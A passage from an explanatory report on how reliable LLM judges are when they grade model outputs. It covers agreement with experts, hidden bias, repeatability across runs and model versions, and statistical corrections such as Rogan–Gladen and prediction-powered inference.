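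Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. With a plain prompt, all six passed at reading star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating news summaries. When four graded examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on the summaries. Results also varied within a task. On the lesion images, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a team with a ten-item rubric would benefit from testing each item separately.

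The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the well-known figure of over 80% agreement, where no model passed. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because only about two of the three experts graded each comparison. Setting one expert aside therefore usually left only one person to compare with.

The alt-test requires the same people to grade every output, which large projects rarely manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human grades for each output, replaces one with the judge's grade, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. A judge passes if the team can be confident that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. The test often needed only about 100 outputs.

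The test covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35%). Using each judge's best prompt raised this to 95 (47%), although choosing the best of several prompts on the same outputs risks the overestimate described in the previous section. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

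One dataset of images had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed the test were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average human grader passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can separate better graders from worse ones, at least where the question has a definite answer.

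Both tests measure whether a judge could replace one member of a panel, but the company wants a judge to grade all 10,000 answers alone. A slightly lenient panel member does limited harm because the other two can outvote them, while a judge working alone would have nobody to outvote it.

### How a judge can agree and still mislead

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a paper mainly about how many human labels a judge can save, also prove that a high agreement rate leaves room for a large bias. The argument takes only a few lines. Let x be the share of all outputs that are bad but get a pass from the judge, and y the share that are good but get a fail. Then

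agreement rate r = 1 − (x + y)

judge bias = x − y

Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, and bias depends on the difference. If every error is a wrongful pass, y is zero and the bias is 1 − r. If every error is a wrongful fail, the bias is −(1 − r). So a judge that agrees with the expert on 85% of outputs can score a model up to 15 points too high or 15 points too low. (The upper extreme requires at least 15% of the outputs to be bad, since otherwise there aren't enough to pass wrongly.)

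This matters most when a team compares models. Suppose 60% of assistant A's answers are good and 85% of assistant B's are, and the judge agrees with the expert on 85% of the answers from each. If all its errors on A are bad answers it passed and all its errors on B are good answers it failed, A scores 75% and B scores 70%, so the judge ranks A first even though B is 25 points better. An agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only when the true gap is more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points here. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them safely on agreement alone would require a rate above 99% for every model.

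That worst case requires the judge to make opposite errors on the two assistants. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity on every model can't reverse a ranking as long as it does better than chance. The judge in the first section's table, with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, passes a share of answers equal to 0.40 + 0.55 × the true share. Two assistants with true shares of 80% and 85% would score 84% and 86.75%, which keeps them in the right order but shrinks the gap by almost half.

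A judge can therefore reverse a ranking only if its error rates differ between models. This can happen when the judge is worse at the task than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy and marks a model correct whenever their answers match. Two stronger models, with 90% and 95% accuracy, get right everything the judge does. The judge scores the weaker of the two at 90%, because it and the model are both right on 80% of questions and both wrong in the same way on 10%. It scores the better model at 85%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal is general for yes/no questions. In a test with ten leading models, the answer key came from Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of a standard multiple-choice test called MMLU. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

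An expert's rubric or reference answer reduces this danger because the judge no longer has to work out the right answer itself. The judge may still treat two models differently for other reasons, such as their style. The practical remedy is to measure the judge's bias separately on each model, which an overall agreement rate can't replace.

### Telling similar systems apart

A company usually needs a judge to compare similar systems, such as this month's version of an assistant and last month's. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Progress Illusion* that standard tests don't show how well judges do this, because the tests mix systems of very different quality. When they compared systems of similar ability, the correlation with human judgments was "concerningly low" for every judge they examined. Judges that compare each output with one from a fixed reference model ranked systems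 well only within a certain range of ability, even where their overall correlation was high.

A high correlation with people across whole systems is fairly easy to reach. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions that need local knowledge, a Llama 3.3 judge correlated with people at above 0.95 in most conditions when the researchers compared whole systems. BLEU, which simply matches words, also exceeded 0.85 in that comparison on the text questions. On single answers, LLM judges correlated with people at only about 0.6 to 0.8.

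Conversely, a judge that is unreliable on each output can still rank systems well, because random errors on single comparisons largely cancel over thousands of them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine systems. Their agreement with human votes was poor, with a median kappa of 0.22. Yet the two best judges ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people, while the worst ordered 15 differently. With only nine systems, however, the researchers couldn't tell from the rankings whether the remaining disagreements were random or systematic.

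Checking one LLM judge against another doesn't show that either is right. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that leading judges' scores correlated at 0.99 across models but 0.72 on single outputs, and attributes much of the consensus to a shared preference for surface features. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reporting agreement on individual labels alongside the correlation between rankings, which is sensible because either can be high while the other is low.

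### Raw agreement, kappa and correlation

When most outputs are good, a judge can have high raw agreement with an expert without being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Google gives the example of a judge that passes everything, though measuring its bias would expose the problem. But if 95% of answers are good and a judge passes a random 95% without reading them, it agrees with the expert on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²) and has no bias. Of these three measures, only kappa, which is zero, shows that the judge does no better than chance.

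People's grades show the same effect in a milder form. In one of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues collected, four annotators answered yes/no questions about how articles framed climate change. Pairs of annotators agreed 79% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.57 because they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance.

Correlation has a different weakness in that it ignores constant offsets. A judge that scores every output one point higher than the expert does is wrong every time, yet its correlation with the expert is perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured both correlation and kappa for 54 judges. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of them also had a kappa in the range that people reach with each other.

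A low kappa doesn't always mean that the judge graded badly. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) compared an LLM judge with an automated release check on 60 cases from a marketing assistant and found a kappa of 0.13. Maiorano attributes the disagreements to slow responses and routing errors, which the release check detected but which don't appear in the text the judge read. Before rewriting a judge's prompt, it is worth checking whether the judge and the expert had the same information.

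### Fields that need expertise

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested how well a general-purpose judge stands in for specialists. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each judged 25 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, choosing the better one in each pair. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

| Field | Experts with each other | Judge with experts | Judge told to act as an expert |
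|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 64% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the judge captured only part of what the experts agreed on. The reasons each side gave are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers a client could take in. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and GPT-4 generally didn't flag this kind of harm.

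With 25 comparisons per field, each comparison accounts for four percentage points, so telling the judge to act as an expert may have changed only one result in each field. The margin of error on 64% is about 19 points, at least as large as the gap between the judge and the experts. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The study is most useful as an account of how a judge without a detailed rubric can go wrong.

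Much better evidence on newer judges comes from mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing score, which was at least 0.9 out of 1. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs.

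| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Agreement rate | Kappa | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38% | 9% | 82% | 0.56 | +6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 40% | 12% | 79% | 0.50 | +5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 75% | 2% | 74% | 0.28 | +23 points |

Gonzalez and colleagues report the pass rates, the shares of flawed proofs that were passed and, for DeepSeek-V3, the share of good proofs that were failed. The other figures are calculated from these.

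DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because it fails more good proofs, which offsets some of the flawed ones it passes. GPT-5.2 Pro agrees with the experts more often but has a slightly larger bias. DeepSeek-V3 may be a reasonable choice for estimating the average quality of a model's proofs, but GPT-5.2 Pro is better for deciding which proofs to trust, though a pass from either judge is limited evidence that a proof is correct. Llama 4 Maverick agrees with the experts 74% of the time, hardly better than the 68% that a judge would get by passing everything.

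The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 too harsh, apparently because they penalised proofs for skipping steps that experts consider obvious. So DeepSeek-V3's small overall bias applies only to this mix of subjects.

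When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, its correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the more permissive rubric, so a judge that fully followed the stricter one might have diverged from them much more. The small change suggests that the judge graded largely by its own standard for a good proof. All seven judges are weaker at mathematics than today's best models, so a current judge would probably pass fewer flawed proofs, but a team would still need to measure how many.

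### When the experts disagree

So far, the expert's grade has been treated as correct. When experts disagree, the reference label depends on how the team combines their grades, and that choice can change the same judge's agreement rate. The team might use one person's grade, as Husain and Shankar recommend for smaller companies, the majority grade, or an adjudicator's decision, as in QEDBench.

Suppose each output is either good or bad, and experts make independent errors at the same rate. If two experts agree 75% of the time, each must be right about 85% of the time (0.854² + 0.146² = 0.75). A perfect judge would then agree with any one expert on only about 85% of outputs, and with the majority grade of three such experts on about 94%. A judge could reach 95% agreement with a single expert only by repeating some of that expert's mistakes.

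The calculation shows that a good judge can agree with an expert more often than a second expert does, because it adds fewer errors of its own. The ceiling for judges is therefore higher than the agreement between humans, which people often treat as the limit. In *Judge's Verdict*, four models scored slightly above the average kappa between people, which was 0.80. Omar and colleagues found that replacing a human grade with the judge's increased agreement within the panel in 49 of the 71 passing cases with the standard prompt.

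However, experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. One psychologist may value directness and another reassurance, and regrading won't make them agree. The majority label then reflects the larger group's preference. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed their test, even though it didn't represent the smaller group. They suggest running the test within each group, or using a stricter version that also fails a judge for making the panel more uniform than people are. It may be simpler for the company to specify in the rubric how to balance speed against warmth, since that is a decision about its product.

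If experts barely agree, comparing a judge with them is close to meaningless. The two replacement tests also fail in opposite directions. In the alt-test, inconsistent graders add so much noise that it is hard for even a good judge to pass. In the AltRA-Test, the permitted loss of agreement grows with human disagreement, so a judge that answers at random can pass once Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of human agreement, falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the AltRA-Test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below that, including people's preferences between AI-generated videos, at 0.04. A team whose experts agree this little should work on the rubric or the choice of graders before testing any judge.

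### Choosing which outputs to label

The simplest way to test a judge is to label a random sample. This gives an unbiased estimate, but estimates from small samples vary a lot, and several methods aim to be more accurate with the same number of labels.

*Metric Match* uses other language models as stand-ins for the expert. The judge and several other models score every output, which costs little. The program then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the expert can label. It measures how closely the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores in each subset, and picks the subset whose correlation is closest to that for all outputs. The expert labels only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the error in estimating a judge's reliability by 18.7% on average compared with random selection, so a team could reach the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. Earlier work by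 Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, compared seven ways of choosing outputs and reported improvements in precision of up to 41%.

Both results are about estimating a correlation or a similar reliability score, which can be high even for a badly biased judge. Metric Match also gives up the guarantee that its estimates are right on average. It relies on the other models disagreeing with the judge in much the same way as the expert does, which they might not do if all the models shared a blind spot. When the task was only deciding whether a judge was reliable enough to deploy, Metric Match beat random selection less convincingly, in 65% of comparisons.

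For the judge in the running example, labeling a random sample would be better than labeling equal numbers of passes and fails, even though random samples contain few bad answers. The judge's most damaging errors are bad answers that it passed, and a random sample would include more of them. A random 100 answers would include about 84 passes, eight of them wrongful, whereas an even split would include 50 passes, only about five of them wrongful. The even split would also show 83% agreement instead of 88% unless the team reweighted the results to match the judge's real mix of passes and fails.

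Asking experts to concentrate on the outputs they find difficult doesn't work well either. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of 17 small open models. It counted a rating as hard if graders still varied around the expected score after allowing for the summary's quality, each grader's strictness and the aspect being rated. Even with only expert raters and the larger models included, the two groups' patterns of difficulty correlated at just 0.09, although their estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.69. Models had particular trouble checking whether a summary was faithful to its source, while people had more trouble with coherence. Models larger than those tested may behave differently, but a team looking for a judge's mistakes should probably start with claims that have to be checked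 against a source, even when a person can check them easily.

Searches of this kind help find faults to fix, so the outputs they turn up belong with the tuning labels. The calibration labels should stay random, because the standard methods for correcting a judge's scores assume a random sample, and they should come from every model in the comparison. If the specialist splits 100 calibration labels evenly between two versions of the assistant, and the judge's error rates are about the same as before, the estimated difference in bias between the versions will have a margin of error of more than 13 points either way. That is far too wide to confirm a three-point improvement from one month to the next.

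## Repeatability and how it differs from accuracy

The company mostly wants to know whether this month's assistant is better than last month's. It can learn this from biased scores if the bias stays the same, so a steady grader may be more useful than one that is right on average but erratic. Premise 3 is that an LLM judge's scores are more repeatable than people's.

"Repeat" can mean three things, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another:

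- Self-consistency: the same grader gives the same output the same grade twice.
- Agreement between graders: different graders give the same output the same grade.
- Rerun stability: the whole evaluation gives the same score when someone repeats it months later on the same outputs.

### Grading the same output twice

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so its verdicts should barely change between runs. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes gave 16 judges the same pairs of answers at least three times at this setting. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts, the judges averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 0.91 on harder questions with objectively correct answers.

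Repeatability can be much worse when models sample randomly. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each. Agreement between a model's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 to 0.79 for checking summaries for factual errors and 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench. Even the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of MT-Bench comparisons. Turning sampling off removed the variation and lowered accuracy on the summaries by less than a point, within the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points.

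Averaging runs has a predictable effect. If a single run has reliability r (the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs), the average of k runs has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. A single run had a reliability of 0.748. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.937 for the average of five runs, which matches the study's result.

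Random variation matters less when the judge grades many outputs. Suppose 5% of verdicts change between two runs, equally often in each direction. The pass rate will typically move by about 0.2 percentage points on 10,000 answers (√500 / 10,000) and about 1.6 points on 200 answers (√10 / 200). *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task and found uncertainty about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models.

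Evaluators measure people's self-consistency less often, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one annotator labelling the grammar of medieval Latin documents gave recurring phrases the same labels more than 99% of the time, weeks or months apart. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people re-rated unclear images after five months, and their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.788. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert with LLMs on three Sumerian myths. When the expert repeated the task months later, they divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the parts differently, often starting a label one part earlier or later. The models' repeated runs didn't show that shift.

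People also get tired. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the items for their human raters to limit the effect of fatigue. Shuffling spreads tired grading across all the systems under test, but it doesn't make the grading more careful. An LLM judge that handles each answer in a separate call avoids the problem.

### The same wrong score every time

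Suppose the specialist would pass exactly 80% of the company's 10,000 answers if there were time to grade them all. The specialist grades a fresh random sample of 200 on five occasions, and the judge grades all 10,000 five times. These results are invented:

| Run | Specialist's estimate | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 83.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 84.0% |
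| 5 | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The specialist's estimates have a standard deviation of 2.8 points and the judge's scores one of 0.07. Anyone who saw only this table would trust the judge, but a typical error depends on both bias and spread:

typical error = √(bias² + standard deviation²)

That is 2.8 points for the specialist and 4.0 for the judge. Averaging another hundred runs of the judge would make the 84% figure very precise, but it would not correct any systematic error.

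The September 2026 study *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* found a much larger gap of this kind. Its 300 responses came from GPT-2, a small, old model, and covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine annotators and two locally run judges scored them from 0 to 100.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
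| Average score minus people's | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Llama was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. On mathematics, its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's scores, so they were almost unrelated to quality even though they barely changed between runs. The nine people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so the human scores are unlikely to be the problem. Both judges are far weaker than current models, and the size of their errors probably wouldn't carry over to a good judge today. But stronger judges can also repeat a mistake. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-consistency of 0.988 but favoured answers in one position, choosing it about 62% of the time when an unbiased judge would have chosen it 50%.

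### Changing the wording or the scale

A judge can give consistent scores with one prompt but quite different scores when the prompt changes slightly. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had LLMs review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The prompt included a sentence telling the models not to inflate or deflate scores. With that sentence removed, the share of papers rated acceptable rose by 8 to 21 percentage points for four models.

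To test the grading scale, Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from rating the similarity of two sentences to rating the quality of summaries. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the LLMs' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure counts constant offsets as disagreement.

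The 0–5 scale was best overall, but its lead over 0–100 was very small, and on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale did best. These results are a weak reason to choose 0–5 but a stronger reason to keep the same scale throughout a series of evaluations. After each judge's scores were converted to a common range, agreement between the three scales was about 0.95 on moral choices and toxic language but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where it fell to 0.48 for the weakest judge, Mistral 7B. Some of that disagreement may be random variation between runs, since the judges' temperature was set to 1.

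These results don't settle whether pass/fail is better, because the study didn't test it.

### Different graders

A team with only one grader, whether an LLM judge or a human specialist, won't see graders disagree until it replaces that grader or compares its scores with someone else's.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared LLM judges with trained people on school essays. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of eleven LLM judges spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven graders tend to span a wider range than two, but even on a like-for-like measure, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the people.

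Twelve judges also scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest averaged 189 points below the human scores and the most lenient 30 points above. All twelve had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team choosing a judge by correlation could easily have picked either the harshest or the most lenient. With a pass mark of 600, switching from the human scores to one of the harsher judges would have changed 56% of all the essays from a pass to a fail.

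People don't always agree well, particularly without shared training. Across 36,464 ICLR submissions, Guo found that the correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20.

Li and colleagues report how reliable the average of 12 people or six LLMs was on several tasks. Solving the formula above for the reliability of a single grader lets us compare one person with one LLM.

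| Task | One person | One LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Toxic language | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Moral choices | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Truthfulness | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Here the LLMs agreed with each other more than people did on the first four tasks and much less on the last two, open-ended answers and summaries. Teams most often need a judge for those two tasks. The figures are rough because each task had only 25 items, and a panel of six current models might agree more closely.

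Results from school assessment are more favourable. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments, asks judges which of two pieces of children's writing is better. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who work there, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that AI judges agree with each other more often than human judges do. Two people agree on about 85% of comparisons, and AI judges agree with people on 82–83%.

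This is compatible with Sunkavalli's results, because choosing the better of two essays hides differences in severity. A harsh judge and a lenient one can pick the same essay from each pair and still disagree about whether it should pass.

Christodoulou and Wheadon also looked for evidence of validity, meaning that the scores measure writing quality. When they split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results correlated from one session to the next about equally well in both groups. In Australian schools, the AI scores rose with age along the curve that earlier research would predict. Christodoulou reads the largest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

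The judges' agreement with people is the strongest evidence here. Older children usually write more, so a judge that simply rewarded length might produce a similar growth curve, and the authors warn that such a judge would also be highly reproducible. They also work for the company whose judges they are assessing. Still, their figures suggest that, when ranking pupils' writing, an AI judge can be more consistent than people and agree with a person nearly as well as another person does.

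### The same evaluation months later

The results of human evaluation change when the annotators change. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether texts were stigmatising 62% of the time. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of them and agreement fell to 39%. The new annotator found stigma in 67% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. If the new annotator had taken over alone, the measured rate of stigma would have more than doubled with no change in the texts.

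Replacing an LLM judge with a newer version can have just as large an effect. Sunkavalli tested five such changes on the Brazilian essays, and all five moved the average score by more than chance would explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points out of 1,000, while the previous Sonnet update had raised it by 45. The smallest shift was 19 points.

Guo reports a more extreme case. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 rated 52 percentage points fewer papers acceptable than Opus 4.6 did. Rerunning either version on a smaller sample changed only one verdict in about two dozen. The newer version was not clearly closer to human reviewers, either. On the smaller sample, the old version rated 82% of papers acceptable and the new one 12%, while human reviewers gave acceptable ratings 31% of the time.

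A new version can also lose the ability to tell outputs apart. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of open models score research proposals. After an update to Mistral Small, 93% of proposals received the same score. The new version still wrote a specific critique of each proposal, so a person skimming the critiques might not have noticed the problem. Qwen became more lenient after its update, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, so a team can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter.

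Some updates barely change a judge's accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between successive releases of MiniMax M2. But judges with equal accuracy can still have different biases, as can judges with equal agreement.

A judge's setup can change without the team knowing. During the work for *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge regraded 75 answers it had previously labelled as endorsing a biased view and gave 24 of them different labels. The researchers hadn't changed anything, but the command-line program they used to reach Gemini had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens (word fragments) to every prompt, which probably caused the difference.

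### Making a rerun comparable

The company should therefore fix the judge's exact model version, the software that calls it, the prompt, the rubric, the grading scale and the temperature. It should also save the raw replies and the code that extracts verdicts from them. Yang and colleagues had judges debate each other, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But their program recorded answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and they hadn't saved the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

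For small evaluations, the company should average several runs or take the majority verdict. On 10,000 answers, one run is usually enough.

It should also store a set of outputs with the specialist's labels, such as the 100 calibration answers, and have the judge regrade them before each evaluation. Suppose the judge changes its verdict on nine of them, eight from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the judge has probably become stricter. The specialist's labels then help show whether the stricter verdicts are better.

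Regrading a small set of answers can reveal large shifts in a judge's scores. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100. Those judges scored essays out of 1,000. A pass or fail carries less information, so the company would probably need to regrade more answers for the same sensitivity.

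Zhang and Yang propose a fuller check using about 200 calls to the judge. If most outputs now get the same score, the team shouldn't use the new version. If the ranking of outputs has changed more than it does between ordinary reruns, the team should regrade everything with the new version or keep the old one. If scores have only shifted up or down overall, the team can adjust them. The exact cut-offs are provisional because the researchers set them after seeing much of their data, but the order of the checks makes sense because no adjustment can fix a judge that gives everything the same score.

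Using a fixed version of the judge works only while the provider keeps it available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. The company can avoid this by using a downloadable model and keeping its own copy. Otherwise, it can store last month's answers and have the new judge grade both months together, as QuantiBias did for comparisons that spanned the software update. Having a judge regrade 10,000 old answers costs little, but the specialist would need about 1,000 hours.

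So premise 3 holds for self-consistency, especially at temperature zero. It holds for reruns months later only if the team controls the judge's version and checks it against stored answers. It doesn't hold in general for agreement between graders, because two LLM judges can differ far more in severity than two trained people. The judge that passes 84% of answers every month still needs correcting, although a constant error is much easier to correct than one that changes.

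## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

The company's judge passes 84% of the answers, but the specialist would pass about 80%. Premise 4 is that a team can correct an error like this with few labels and at lower total cost. This section first examines whether the correction works, because the number of labels and the cost matter only if it does.

### Why the raw score is biased

Let t be the share of outputs that are truly good, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge passes a fraction q1 of the good outputs and wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q0 of the bad ones. The share it passes overall, p, is therefore

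p = q1 × t + (1 − q0) × (1 − t) = (q0 + q1 − 1)t + (1 − q0).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For that judge, p = 0.6t + 0.3.

| True pass rate | Judge reports | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

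The two kinds of error cancel when a model's true rate is 75%. The judge scores models too high below that rate and too low above it.

Youden's J, q0 + q1 − 1, is the judge's pass rate on good outputs minus its pass rate on bad ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 passes both equally often, so its scores contain no information about quality.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for t gives

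t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

A raw score of 0.60 from the example judge becomes (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50. For the company's judge, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, a raw score of 84% becomes 0.44 / 0.55 = 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

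The formula's weak point is that dividing by J magnifies errors in the raw score. A one-point error becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and ten points when J is 0.1. The formula can also give impossible scores. If the example judge passed only 25% of outputs, the corrected score would be −8%, probably because its specificity had been estimated too low. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1.

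Some teams only need to know whether a model fails too often. For this, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the failure limit to account for the judge's errors instead of correcting the judge's score. If at most 10% of outputs may be bad, the example judge should mark at most 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 16% of outputs as bad, before any allowance for sampling error.

The same correction works for scales with more than two grades, but it requires knowing how often the judge gives each grade to outputs of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-grade scale with a judge that avoided the extremes. The judge gave about 312 "weak accepts" when the true number was 250, and the correction, using 200 labels, reduced the count to about 265. But six grades involve 30 error rates, and some grades are rare, so the corrected counts also varied more between simulations. This is another reason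 to prefer pass or fail when labels are scarce.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method, usually shortened to PPI, that doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the team adds the average difference on that sample:

PPI estimate = judge's mean on all outputs + mean of (human grade − judge grade) on the labelled outputs.

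Suppose the example judge passes 60% of all outputs and the true rate is 50%. The specialist labels 200 outputs at random and, by chance, 108 of them (54%) are good. The judge passes 97 of the good outputs and 28 of the 92 bad ones, for a total of 125, or 62.5% of the sample. PPI then estimates the true rate as 60% + (54% − 62.5%) = 51.5%.

The same sum in a different order shows why this helps:

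estimate = human mean on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's mean on all outputs − judge's mean on the labelled outputs), with λ = 1.

The specialist's labels alone would give an estimate of 54%. PPI lowers it because the judge passed a larger share of the labelled outputs than of outputs in general, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

How far to lower it should depend on how well the judge tracks people. The tuned version, from *PPI++* (2023), lets λ vary. Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Dorner and colleagues give the weight that makes the estimate most precise. With unlimited judged outputs, it is the covariance of the human and judge grades divided by the variance of the judge's grades. For pass/fail grades this works out as

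λ = J × t(1 − t) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.24 = 0.625.

Tuned PPI then gives 0.54 + 0.625 × (0.60 − 0.625) = 52.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from the same 200 labels, gives 49.8%.

When these estimates all use the same random labels, PPI is a weighted average of the specialist's own pass rate and the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate gets a weight of λ × J, which is about 60% in plain PPI and 37.5% in tuned PPI here. Rogan–Gladen came closest to the truth in this sample because chance skewed the number of good outputs, which it doesn't use. It does worse when chance skews the error rates, because it uses nothing else from the labels.

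### The margins of error from 200 labels

To compare the methods, suppose the judge has graded so many outputs that its 60% pass rate is exact, and the 200 random labels contain the expected 100 good and 100 bad outputs. All the estimates are then 50%, and the 95% margin for each is 1.96 times the square root of its variance.

| Method | Variance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grading of the 200 | 0.25 / 200 = 0.00125 | ±6.9 points |
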